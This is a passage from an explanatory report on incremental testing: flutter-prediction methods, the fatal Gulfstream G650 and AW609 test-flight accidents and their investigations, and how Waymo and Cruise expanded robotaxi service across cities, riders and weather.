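| 1 | 274 | No reasonable value | 405 |
| 2 | 356 | Widely scattered, then reasonable above 350 | 405 |
| 3 | 438 | About 460 | 405 |
| 4 | 445 | 470 | 405 |

The wing fluttered at about 460 knots. Damping had shown no clear decline until somewhere between 350 and 375 knots, so no curve fitted to data from lower speeds could have predicted the flutter speed. The last prediction was 10 knots too high. Different ways of extrapolating the same data also gave predictions up to 30 knots apart, twice the gap between the last test point and flutter.

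Flutter began as the pilot accelerated slowly from that last point. Tech Briefs' *Aerostructures Test Wing* reports that the wing went from stable to unstable in five seconds, while the speed rose only from Mach 0.825 to Mach 0.830. The engineers knew that flutter was close and had hoped to save the wing. They told the pilot to stop as soon as they saw the flutter, but the wing broke in about two seconds, roughly the time it took to make the call.

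Lind also compared five methods using the data from each Mach number separately. Besides damping, the flutter margin and the flutterometer, he tested an "envelope function", which tracks the outline of a decaying vibration, and a statistical model (ARMA) of the wing's response to turbulence. The speeds below are in feet per second, and a dash means the method gave an impossible answer, such as a negative speed.

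| Mach number | Damping | Flutter margin | Envelope function | ARMA | Flutterometer | True flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | – | 732 | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | – | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | – | – | – | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

At Mach 0.80, the four methods that use only flight data predicted the flutter speed to within 15 feet per second, although three of the predictions were too high. At lower Mach numbers the methods often failed, partly because they needed three good measurements and had at most two. The flutter margin produced no prediction below Mach 0.75. In theory it behaves more smoothly, but that helped little when the engineers could barely detect one of the two modes. On this wing, the two modes' frequencies also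 stayed apart until very close to flutter, which left little early convergence to detect.

The flutterometer predicted slightly low flutter speeds in every row, which is the safe direction. However, the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, and Lind estimated the other "true" speeds from the characteristics of the model and assumptions about how the wing would behave. This weakens the evidence, because comparing predictions with those estimates favors a method that also uses a model.

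The flutterometer kept predicting flutter at 405 knots because its programmers let the error bounds grow but never shrink, and left most of the underlying model unchanged. They kept the bounds from shrinking because a test point that failed to excite the bending mode could not show that an earlier error had disappeared. The model already predicted flutter at too low a speed, and Lind acknowledges that this setup made a cautious answer almost certain. A harder test would start with a model that predicts flutter at too high a speed.

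Lind and colleagues later modified the program to correct its model as well as its error bounds. Its predictions then came within 10 knots of the true flutter speed using data from any test point. But they made those changes after the wing had broken, using data from the same wing, so the result does not show how well the new version would predict flutter on another aircraft.

Lind suggests using the flutterometer at low speeds, then relying more on the flight data as the aircraft approaches the speed the flutterometer predicted. This would give the team an early estimate to plan around and a more accurate one later. On the test wing, however, following that advice meant flying 55 knots past the "worst-case" speed to find the real limit.

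### Flying past flutter

Karpel and Sodja (2023) describe another approach, a wind-tunnel method in which engineers add a stabilising mass to a wing so that it flutters at a higher speed. While the modified wing is still stable, they can shake the mass and measure the response to work out the speed at which the original wing would have fluttered.

NASA's X-56A used a control system for a similar purpose. Lockheed Martin built the tailless drone, which has a 28-foot wingspan, for the US Air Force's research laboratory. It flutters when its whole body pitches up and down in time with the bending of its flexible wings. The control system can suppress this by moving the flaps along the wings' trailing edges. Lockheed Martin lost the first of the two aircraft on its first takeoff with the flexible wings, but in 2018 and 2019 NASA flew the second beyond the speed at which it would flutter without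 the control system.

The control system made prediction harder. While it was working, the aircraft could stay well damped at speeds where it would have fluttered on its own, so the damping the engineers saw no longer showed the speed at which flutter would start without the system. They needed to know whether the aircraft was safe with the system active, and also how it would behave without it.

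*Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team cleared each speed. They first flicked the outer flaps for a quarter of a second and required a damping ratio above 4 percent. At 4 percent, each peak of the vibration is about 78 percent as high as the last. A pilot on the ground then checked how the aircraft handled in climbs, descents and banks of up to 45 degrees.

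Next, the engineers fed a mixture of frequencies into the control system to measure how much error it could tolerate. They required a gain margin above 3 decibels, so the feedback could become about 40 percent stronger without making the aircraft unstable. They also required a phase margin above 30 degrees, so the feedback could lag by a further twelfth of a cycle and the aircraft would still be stable. If either margin was too small, or the trend suggested it would be too small at the next speed, they retuned the controls before going faster.

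Finally, they moved all the flaps in carefully chosen patterns and used the response to estimate how the aircraft would behave without the control system. From this they calculated the flutter margin. The team increased speed by 10 knots at a time until the aircraft was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, then by 5 knots at a time. Early predictions were far off, but once the aircraft was 10 knots below the true flutter speed, the estimate was within 1 knot of it. Natural flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and at 114 knots with a full load.

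To check this directly, the team moved the flaps sharply and then held them still. The control system took over again after one cycle of vibration in the first tests, and after three or four in later ones. The vibration shrank below the flutter speed and grew above it. About 2 knots above the flutter speed, the aircraft was close to its test limits by the third cycle, and the team stopped raising the speed for these tests.

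With the controls active, the team continued testing up to 120 knots. The flutter margin could no longer guide the speed increases, because it only predicts the speed at which stability will be lost. Instead, the team relied on the damping and control margins it measured at each speed, and on its judgement of how they would change at the next. It was still extrapolating, but the danger was now that the control system would no longer be able to keep the aircraft stable.

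A European team later flew a 7-metre drone called P-FLEX past its flutter speed in a similar way. *Lessons Learned from Flight Testing Active Flutter Suppression Technologies* (Bartasevicius, Teubl and colleagues, 2024) describes the last flight, in May 2023, when the crew turned the suppression off to confirm the predicted limit of about 56 metres per second. The drone had earlier flown at 54 metres per second for 90 seconds without damage. This time the air was rougher, but the crew noticed nothing unusual and accelerated to 59, apparently well past the limit.

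In fact, the left wing had already fluttered at about 56 metres per second, and the vibration had damaged the mount of the weighted rod that made it flutter at that speed. The damage changed how the drone vibrated and let it fly faster, so the crew could learn nothing about the undamaged aircraft from their success at 59. They switched the suppression on and reached 61 before they saw that one rod was missing and the other was hanging loose. The flutter signal had been visible in the telemetry, but the data kept dropping out and the crew had too little experience with the signal to recognise it.

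## Why have some flight-test build-ups ended in accidents?

The P-FLEX crew damaged a drone because they did not recognise a warning in patchy telemetry. Before two fatal accidents with crewed aircraft, the test teams had noticed warning signs on earlier flights and judged them harmless. Both teams were widening the limits in fairly small steps.

### The Gulfstream G650 at Roswell

On April 2, 2011, two pilots and two engineers were testing takeoffs in a Gulfstream G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico. The aircraft stalled as it lifted off, slid into a concrete structure and burned, and all four died. This account follows *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

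To simulate an engine failure, the crew pulled the right engine back to idle at 105 knots. They raised the nose at about 127 knots and aimed for 135, the "takeoff safety speed" that the aircraft should have at a height of 35 feet.

Near the ground, an aircraft gets more lift at a given angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. But its wings also stall at a smaller angle. Gulfstream's engineers knew this and subtracted 2 degrees from the stalling angle high above the ground to estimate the angle near it, a correction supported by wind-tunnel tests and earlier Gulfstream aircraft. In March 2011 the engineer leading the takeoff tests cut the correction to 1.6 degrees. He used flight data, but apparently assumed that the wing's maximum lift was the same at both heights. Airflow simulations after the accident put the correction at up to 3.25 degrees.

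| Conditions on the last takeoff | Angle of attack (degrees) |
|---|---|
| Stall in free air | 14.7 |
| Predicted stall near the ground | 13.1 |
| Stall warning, as set that day | 12.3 |
| Stall warning, at its earlier setting | 11.6 |
| Actual stall | 11.2 |

The warning came from a stick shaker, which vibrates the pilot's controls. The team had raised its threshold in early March because it kept interrupting tests. Even at the earlier setting, the warning would have come too late on the last takeoff. When the shaker did go off, the pilot correctly pushed the nose down until the shaking stopped, but the wing was still stalled because the threshold was above the real stalling angle.

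The right wing had stalled twice before in the same programme, on November 16, 2010, and March 14, 2011. Both times the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after liftoff, at an angle of attack of about 11.5 degrees, and the pilots recovered by lowering the nose.

After the first roll, the team blamed the pilot for raising the nose too far and flew the test again immediately. The pilot later showed colleagues the 11.5-degree figure, and nobody asked whether the wing had stalled below the 12.2 degrees predicted at the time.

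After the second incident, the pilots called it a stall while still in the cockpit, and the lead engineer also worried that it was one. But he expected a stall only at 13 degrees or more, so he and a senior test pilot ruled it out. They blamed sideslip, in which the nose points to one side of the direction of travel. They thought it was worse because the yaw damper, an automatic system that steadies the nose, was off. They stopped the one-engine takeoffs until the damper was working again.

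The team stopped but fixed the wrong problem. It had used the predicted stalling angle to dismiss the measurements that could have corrected that prediction. The restriction on the damper dated only from March, so it could not have caused the almost identical roll the previous November. The NTSB concluded that the data from the two flights were enough to work out the ground's real effect on the stall.

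### The takeoff speed nobody could reach

A wrong stalling angle alone need not have caused a crash, but Gulfstream's takeoff speeds were also too low. The NTSB points out that a team can run these tests safely without knowing the exact angle if its takeoff speeds are right, because a faster aircraft needs less angle of attack to fly.

Gulfstream had promised buyers that the G650 could take off from a 6,000-foot runway, and a lower takeoff safety speed shortens the distance needed. It set that speed at the legal minimum, then worked backwards to the speeds for raising the nose and lifting off. This method had worked on an older Gulfstream, the GIV, whose takeoff safety speed would otherwise have been slightly below the minimum. But regulators had since changed how they calculated the minimum, and the G650 could not achieve a speed as low as the new one.

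All 11 completed takeoffs on the day of the accident overshot their target speeds by 4 to 12 knots. The team treated this as a piloting problem. In February a pilot had come within about 3 knots of the target by pulling abruptly on the controls with 70 to 75 pounds of force. The legal limit was 75 pounds. At Roswell the crew pulled more gently but spent less and less time at the target pitch of 9 degrees before raising the nose further.

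The lead engineer had told the crew to abandon a takeoff if the pitch reached 11 degrees early on. The limit was not on the test cards, and Gulfstream's pilots and engineers disagreed about when the 9-degree pitch target stopped applying. Two runs before the accident, the nose passed 11 degrees about half a second after liftoff. An engineer in the telemetry trailer remarked that the pitch was a little high, and the pilot replied that they were trying to capture the speed. On the accident run, he did not pause at 9 degrees.

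After the accident Gulfstream recalculated the takeoff safety speed for those conditions as 150 knots, 15 higher than the crew's target.

Someone could have stopped the tests for a proper review at several points. Gulfstream's safety review board had approved the plan in October 2010, but nobody reconvened the board after either roll. The vice president who co-chaired it did not know that engineers had changed the stall estimate and the warning threshold. The lead engineer, who was planning tests, running them and analysing the results, finished a draft report on the aircraft's lowest possible takeoff speeds only a week before the crash. The group that set the target speeds did not review the draft until a month afterwards.

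Gulfstream wanted certification by the third quarter of 2011. Two days before the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused a request to rearrange some tests and complained of an "overly aggressive schedule". The NTSB found that schedule pressure had probably contributed to the poor investigation of the rolls. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure was a factor. It did concede that its ambitious timetable might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions.

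### The AW609 over northern Italy

The AW609 takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its two rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. On October 30, 2015, a prototype broke up during a dive near Tronzano Vercellese, and both test pilots died. *Accident occurred to the AgustaWestland AW609 aircraft registration marks N609AG*, the final report by ANSV, Italy's air-safety investigator, describes an oscillation that the pilot's corrections made worse.

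In 2013 the manufacturer had given this prototype a smaller tail fin and a more tapered rear fuselage. It checked the new shape with airflow calculations, simulations and test flights, but not in a wind tunnel. Pilots had flown the prototype to 285 knots with the new tail. The next test point was the design dive speed of 293 knots, where dynamic pressure is about 6 percent higher.

The crew flew three dives that day, reaching 303, 295 and 306 knots, all past the test point. The new shape had previously been tested only to 285 knots, so the first dive exceeded that speed by 18 knots. Dynamic pressure was about 15 percent higher at 306 knots than at 285.

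The third dive followed a 180-degree turn:

| Seconds from the start of the test | Event |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | Slight oscillations begin, first in roll and then in yaw (the nose swinging from side to side) |
| 21 | The pilot remarks on them |
| 23 | He starts to correct the roll |
| 24 | An amber warning about directional control appears |
| 27 | He uses the pedals against the yaw |
| 33 | The right rotor strikes the wing |

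Each time the pilot tried to correct the roll, the control software also commanded yaw, as it would to keep a turn coordinated. The yaw commands pushed the nose in the direction it was already swinging, so each cycle added to the motion, as in flutter. The sideslip reached 10.5 degrees, against a limit of 4 at that speed, and the rotor blades tilted far enough to hit the wings and damage fuel and hydraulic lines.

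The manufacturer had seen smaller oscillations of this kind on earlier flights, and they had died away on their own, which is probably why the crew left the new ones alone for the first 19 seconds. Each cycle took eight to ten seconds, so the crew and the ground team had only about two cycles to notice that the oscillations were growing. The planned test involved shaking the aircraft at about 4.5 cycles per second, more than 30 times as fast.

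A more serious warning had come in July 2014, when the same prototype's right wing stalled in a tight turn. The aircraft slipped sideways and a rotor lightly struck the wing, but the crew landed safely. The company restricted that kind of manoeuvre and added the directional-control warning that later appeared in the fatal dive. The crew were required to stop the test only if the warning light was red, and an amber light required no action. These changes addressed how the first strike had happened, but the rotor could still hit the wing in other ways.

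### What the simulator had shown

The manufacturer considered its simulator runs and earlier flights sufficient preparation for 293 knots. After the accident, ANSV and the company ran the simulator with the same software and flight conditions but could not reproduce the oscillation. They could reproduce it only by making the simulated aerodynamics very different from the real aircraft's. The absence of trouble in the earlier simulator runs was therefore weak evidence that the dive was safe.

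ANSV blamed the oscillations, the control software and the simulator's failure to predict the oscillations. It also thought the extreme speed had probably made them more persistent, and that data on the new tail at that speed were lacking. The NTSB took part in the investigation with the manufacturer as its technical adviser. In comments that ANSV appended to the report, it argued that neither the speed nor the new tail contributed, because the crew had flown the same test point twice that day without trouble. The third attempt differed in its more abrupt entry and the pilot's long series of roll corrections.

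The two good dives show that the speed alone was not enough to cause the accident. The pilot made no deliberate roll corrections in those dives, so they don't rule out speed as a contributing factor. The same corrections might have been harmless at 285 knots, and nobody had tested them at 293.

### Which part of the build-up failed?

Both teams had a wrong model, which is the kind of error a build-up is meant to expose. The build-up at Roswell didn't expose it because the engineers trusted the prediction more than the measurement. On the AW609, the measurements looked reassuring because the oscillations had died away before, and the team wrongly assumed they would also do so at a higher speed.

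The clearest failure at Roswell was therefore that the team explained away a warning sign. An explanation for a warning sign should at least fit earlier events of the same kind, but the team explained two rolls separately even though they were the same size, to the same side and at the same angle of attack. Repetition is a reason to look for a shared cause, whether the event is a dropped wing or, as with Waymo in 2026, several cars driving into a freeway construction zone.

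Overly large steps are a weaker explanation. Two runs before the crash, the G650's angle of attack had peaked at 10.3 degrees, less than 1 degree below the angle at which it later stalled, so the last increment was small. But the team was not controlling that angle. Everyone was watching the speed at 35 feet, and nobody in the trailer was assigned to watch the angle of attack near the ground. Smaller steps would probably have only delayed the accident by a few takeoffs. Step size is a better explanation for the AW609 accident, in which the aircraft went well past its planned speed in a shape for which there was little high-speed data, although the investigators disagree about how much this mattered.

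Schedule pressure makes the other failures more likely, because a proper investigation takes time. It is also harder to establish than a wrong stalling angle, and the NTSB relied mainly on interviews, correspondence and the order in which Gulfstream did the work for evidence of it. The other failures can also occur without schedule pressure. ANSV reports none on the AW609 team, which still treated the aircraft's oscillations as harmless.

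### What changed afterwards

Gulfstream suspended takeoff performance tests until December 2011. It began calculating takeoff speeds with a simulation of the whole manoeuvre, and changed the stall warning to account for height above the ground. It increased thrust by 5 percent to meet the promised 6,000-foot takeoff distance, which no change in piloting technique could have achieved. The FAA certified the aircraft in September 2012, about a year later than planned.

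The NTSB asked the FAA to warn other manufacturers that a wing's maximum lift may be lower near the ground. The technical literature was contradictory on this point. The NTSB also recommended an outside audit of Gulfstream's safety management before the company's next major programme. The FAA had no formal authority over manufacturers' development flights, so the NTSB asked the Flight Test Safety Committee, a volunteer industry group, to provide general guidance on running them.

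In November 2014, the Flight Test Safety Committee's reply, *NTSB Recommendations A-12-59/A-12-60/A-12-61* (2014), listed all three recommendations addressed to the committee as still open. The committee published *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) nearly six years after the Roswell crash and more than a year after the AW609 crash.

The guidance calls for planned reviews, or "control gates", at which specialists check that the team has analysed earlier results, and that those results match predictions, before it starts tests that depend on them. The safety review board should also meet again after any unexpected event. Any team member can call off a test, and must do so if they doubt the safety margin. These rules closely address the gaps at Gulfstream, but manufacturers decide whether to adopt them.

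After the Italian accident, ANSV recommended reviews of the AW609's high-speed aerodynamics and control software. The manufacturer revised the software and planned extensive wind-tunnel tests. ANSV also wanted flight recorders to be compulsory on experimental aircraft, and considered the reply from the UN's aviation agency inadequate. The AW609 had a recorder only because the manufacturer chose to fit one, and it did not record position or ground speed. The aircraft was still in certification testing in February 2026, according to AIN's *Leonardo Planning for AW609 Tiltrotor To Enter Service in 2027* (2026).

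### Hazards that leave no accident report

Accident reports are a biased sample of flight testing. Gulfstream had encountered sudden rolls on two earlier aircraft and handled them well. A GIV stalled near the ground and struck the runway with its right wingtip. The company found that the stall had come 2 degrees early and developed devices to slow its spread across the wing. The later GV rolled more than 20 degrees just after liftoff, which engineers traced mainly to a crosswind at very low speed. The NTSB's report mentions both programmes only as background to the G650.

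The company's chief test pilot suggested that those events got more attention because the FAA took part in the flights. They were also more violent, with a scraped wingtip in one case and a hard landing in the other. The G650's two rolls ended without damage, which made them easier to dismiss.

Hindsight adds a second bias. The Flight Test Safety Committee tells teams to expect some anomalous results, and many of these must have harmless causes. If teams explain away 100 anomalies and 98 are harmless, investigators will write about the other two, and readers will conclude that the danger was obvious. Judging how well build-up works would require counting the hazards that teams caught, the ones they missed without harm, and the false alarms.

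Nobody could have given that count for the G650, because Gulfstream had no formal system for reporting events such as the two rolls. If the crew had paused at 9 degrees on the last run and landed safely, the programme would have looked like another successful build-up, even though the stall warning was still set too high.

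## How have robotaxi operators extended service to new cities, weather and riders?

A robotaxi company can expand by entering a new city, adding streets in a city it already serves, carrying new kinds of riders, driving in worse weather or changing its vehicles. Waymo, which traces its start to a Google project founded in 2009, has done all of these, and since 2025 it has often done several at once. Cruise and Tesla expanded in a different order or at a different pace.

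### From the Phoenix suburbs to 14 cities

Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in October 2020, in about 50 square miles of suburbs near Phoenix, where the streets are mostly wide and straight and it seldom rains. It could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, and it opened the service to everyone there in June 2024. In Los Angeles, it started with 63 square miles in March 2024 and had expanded to about 80 when it opened to everyone in November. By then, its Phoenix service area had reached 315 square miles. Waymo added Austin in March 2025, with 37 square miles, and Atlanta in June, with 65.

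Waymo provided more than 14 million trips in 2025, over three times as many as the year before, according to its *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026) reports that the company started service in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on February 24, 2026, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles.

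Counts of Waymo's cities differ because people count different things. Waymo counted 14 on September 1, 2026, when it took its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. That number covers cities where the public can ride without a specialist in the car, even if only by invitation. Besides these three and the five cities of 2025, it appears to include Miami, Orlando, Nashville, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio.

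Herger (2026), in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, counted 15 cities with Waymo fleets on the same day, but a city can have a fleet before the public can ride in it. The fifteenth is probably Las Vegas, where Waymo had announced employee-only trips in July. By mid-October, anyone with the app could apparently ride in all of the other 14 cities except Denver, which fits a count of 13.

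Waymo itself has blurred the distinction between cities open to anyone and cities with an interest list. On July 8, Waymo (2026) wrote that anyone could download the app and hail a car in "over 10 cities". Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were then still taking riders from an interest list, so at most eight cities were open to anyone.

An operator can add more territory in cities it already serves than it does by opening in a new one. On October 27, 2026, Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles over the following week, more than four times the area it had opened in Denver. The additions were in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had carried its first public riders in San Diego only eight weeks earlier.

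The announcement named new destinations, such as Nashville's zoo, but included no safety evidence for the new streets. Adding streets next to familiar ones is probably the mildest kind of expansion, because the weather, road signs and local driving habits stay much the same. But even a single new junction or railway crossing can be unlike anything in the old area.

### The stages within a city

Waymo usually opens a city in four stages. Specialists first drive the cars to map the lanes, stop signs and crosswalks, then stay at the wheel for practice drives with the software in control. Next, employees ride without a specialist in the car. The company then invites people from an interest list, and finally it lets anyone hail a car.

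Removing the specialist is the riskiest of these changes, because nobody in the car can then correct a mistake before it causes harm. The two later stages change who rides and how many trips the cars make, but the driving task stays nearly the same. Employees are useful first passengers because they can report a strange turn in detail, but their presence does not protect pedestrians or other drivers.

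Dates for the last two stages are public for most of the 2026 cities:

| City | First public riders | Open to everyone | Time between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | February 24 | August 4 | 23 weeks | Bloomberg, Waymo |
| Houston | February 24 | August 20 | 25 weeks | Bloomberg, Waymo |
| San Antonio | February 24 | October 14 | 33 weeks | Bloomberg, Waymo |
| Nashville | April | June 25 | 8 to 12 weeks | Waymo |
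| San Diego, Tampa | September 1 | October 14 | 6 weeks | Waymo, Waymo |
| Denver | September 1 | Not by October 14 | – | Waymo, Waymo |

The invited stage became much shorter over the year, except in San Antonio, where a pause in service after floodwater carried away an empty car may explain part of the wait. The invited stage could still include many riders. Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas before it opened the service to everyone, so by then the last stage was mainly a commercial step.

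When Waymo opened its Nashville service to everyone, it supported the decision with its safety record in other cities. Waymo wrote that its cars had serious or fatal crashes 94 percent less often than human drivers in comparable conditions, and that the same standard applied to "every mile we drive in Tennessee". The company publishes its crash data and methods, so outsiders can check the 94 percent figure. But the data come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so they don't establish that the figure also holds in Tennessee, though Waymo's assertion was plausible.

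The September update brought the record to 270 million miles, still from those five areas. The record includes no miles from cities where service opened in 2026.

### Denver, from arrival to public rides

On September 2, 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it was coming to Denver with Jaguars using its fifth-generation driving system and Zeekr vans using the sixth. The vehicles started in downtown, Cherry Creek and the River North Arts District, according to The Denver Gazette's *Waymo's driverless cars will face big test in Denver* (2025).

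By March 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars had spent five months mapping Denver with employees in the driver's seat. Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* reports that Waymo had originally planned to open there "early in 2026" but now had no estimate more specific than later that year.

On July 8, Waymo announced that its specialists would soon leave the cars. A month later, employees were riding in driverless cars but the public could not yet, according to Krystal 93's *Driverless Waymos are now cruising around Denver* (2026). In late August, Chuang's *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* (2026) reported that dozens of the vans, which Waymo now calls Ojais, had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside. On Chuang's demonstration ride, the van stopped at stop signs and paused for pedestrians, but one good ride is very little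 evidence about rare failures.

Waymo began public rides in Denver on September 1. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) describes a service of "dozens" of cars in 60 square miles, covering most of the city but not the airport. Waymo chose the first riders from tens of thousands of people who had downloaded the app.

The employee-only stage therefore lasted at most 55 days. Suppose that 36 cars each drove 100 miles a day throughout:

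36 × 100 × 55 = 198,000 miles

Waymo estimates that human drivers in Atlanta would have about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles, or one every 4.5 million. At that rate, they would average only 0.04 such crashes in 198,000 miles, so having none over that distance could not show whether a system was very safe or several times worse than a human driver. Driving that far could reveal more frequent problems, such as cars blocking a particular junction, but for serious crashes Waymo had to rely on evidence from other cities.

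That evidence applies less well to Denver because much of Waymo's record comes from the older Jaguars, while Denver's riders travel in the Ojai with the sixth-generation system. The public service therefore combined a new city with a fairly new vehicle, and flight-test teams try to avoid making two such changes at once.

Waymo's posts about the specialists' arrival and departure include dates and vehicle types, but no Denver mileage, test results or count of specialist interventions. Residents therefore had to rely on the company's account of what the testing had found. Before each deployment, Waymo also runs an internal review against twelve approval criteria, which it has published.

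About three weeks after the public opening, a driverless Waymo drove into a Denver farmers market, and market staff had to guide it back onto the street, according to WGAU's *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market* (2026). Months of mapping had not prevented the mistake. Farmers markets are temporary, so a map made on another day may not show them, and a written ODD easily leaves out conditions like this.

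### New riders and new vehicles

Some expansions add new riders on streets the cars already serve. Waymo introduced accounts for teenagers in Phoenix and then, on September 22, 2026, in 50 square miles of Nashville. Riders aged 13 to 17 can travel alone if they link their account to a parent's. Waymo first tried the service with a small group of local teenagers.

The software drives a 15-year-old the same way it drives an adult, so crash statistics are fairly good evidence of a teenager's risk of being in a crash. They are weaker evidence of what happens after a car breaks down with only a child inside. Waymo has specially trained support agents for teenagers' trips. Its announcement included favourable comments from one family and a study of how reliable rides affected interns' stress, but no data on how teenagers coped when a trip went wrong.

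Airport service expands in stages, as city service does. In late 2025, Waymo offered driverless rides at Miami's airport only to employees. In Las Vegas, where its service area was 24 square miles in October 2026, it gave airport access first to existing riders in the city. Freeways are a separate step, and employees take trips on them before the public can.

Operators return to an earlier stage of testing when they introduce a new vehicle model. In July 2026, Waymo was driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with specialists on board, even though the same sixth-generation software had begun to operate other cars. Some results from those cars may not apply to a model with different sensor positions, brakes or body dimensions. Similarly, the X-29 team rechecked loads after a software change because the earlier results came from a different combination of machine and software.

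### Rain and fog

Waymo's 2021 permit in California covered rain and fog. In 2023, however, heavy fog in San Francisco led several Waymo cars to pull over and obstruct traffic, according to The Denver Gazette. Stopping is the standard response when an automated driving system reaches its limits, and it is usually safe for a single car. But fog affects a whole neighbourhood at once, so many cars may stop together.

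By October 2025 Waymo was more confident, stating in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its software "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures". Its cars had driven through such weather in public, and their crash record includes those miles. But Waymo did not break that record down by weather in the post, so readers could not tell whether the cars were as safe in thick fog as on a clear day.

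Waymo appears to treat heavy rain with local flooding as beyond its operating limits. It suspended Bay Area service on November 18, 2026 because of those conditions, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The company had tracked the storm for hours and reduced operations before stopping. Photos on social media still showed a stalled Waymo blocking a San Francisco street as the water rose, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*.

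Waymo's next pause was more cautious. Leib (2026), in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, reports that the company planned to stop service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the main storm arrived, because forecasters expected severe rain and unusually high tides. California's permit covered "all rain", so both times Waymo set itself much stricter limits than its permit required. It could act quickly because it controls the whole fleet.

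### Snow

Snow changes what sensors detect and how tyres grip. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that slush can blind sensors and that snow hides lane markings. Black ice is nearly invisible even to advanced sensors. Partly cleared roads are also difficult, because human drivers use subtle cues such as snowbanks to find the edge of the lane.

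In July 2025, David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told Boston's city council that the company had not yet validated its system for driverless operation in snow. A spokesperson said Waymo would pause service in weather the technology could not handle, Smart Cities Dive reports.

That October, Waymo described a four-step method for winter weather:

1. Study the conditions. Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, in conditions from a light dusting to slush and ice.
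2. Design one system that works in all of them. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when grip is poor. Heaters and cleaners keep the sensors clear, and each car shares what it learns about the weather with the rest of the local fleet.
3. Validate it on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On a closed course, engineers can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. In simulation, they can recreate events that are too rare to wait for, such as heavy snow in New Orleans.
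4. Expand service with clear rules about the local conditions in which cars may operate.

The order resembles a build-up, but there is little public evidence for it. Even 99,999 miles would be less than 0.1 percent of the 100 million driverless miles that Waymo says informed the sixth-generation system. The company did not say how many of the snow miles involved ice, how often a specialist had to take over, or what result would count as passing the third step.

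Robotaxi engineers also cannot choose the weather they test in, whereas a flight-test team that needs data at 43,000 feet can climb there on the next clear day. Waymo brought its cars to Denver in time for winter, but that winter was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, told Westword that this did not matter much because what one vehicle learns benefits all of them, whether in snow in Minneapolis or a freeze in Florida.

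Karp's argument is reasonable for general skills, such as recognising slush or braking gently on ice, but less convincing for local knowledge, such as which streets the city ploughs late and where meltwater freezes overnight. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo should collect four seasons of data in the Northeast before it carries paying riders there.

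In February 2026, Waymo was still validating its sixth-generation system in snowy cities (Waymo, 2026). In March it released videos of its vehicles driving through snow in Denver, Detroit, New York and other cities. The videos show that the vehicles can drive in snow at least some of the time, but Waymo chose which videos to release.

Denver is the first Waymo city with substantial snow, averaging about 56 inches a year compared with less than five in Nashville, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo did not say at the opening whether its cars would carry riders in snow. By early December 2026, there were still no public reports that they had done so or that Waymo had ruled it out. Opening in September let the company start in dry weather and decide about snow later.

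European Union rules make weather limits part of the operational design domain (ODD) that authorities approve, so Waymo would have to settle those limits with regulators before launching there. The rules also require a car to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop, when it reaches the boundary of its ODD. Waymo planned to begin mapping Munich in autumn 2026 for a service in late 2027, so its approval will need to either cover Bavarian winter weather or explicitly bar its cars from driving in it.

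### Cruise

Cruise grew quickly from the 30 cars covered by its first commercial permit. By August 2023 it was running about 100 driverless cars in San Francisco by day and 300 by night. It was also expanding to other cities. Gizmodo lists Phoenix, Miami, Nashville and several Texas cities among Cruise's locations.

On August 10, 2023, California's utilities commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

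On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A Level 4 system must have a fallback such as pulling over, but here it made her injuries worse because the software had not detected that she was under the car.

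The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said the company had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at the time. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

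Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. It told federal regulators that, without the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles. Even at the higher of those rates, there was about a 60 percent chance of driving that far without such a crash:

e^(−5/10) ≈ 0.61

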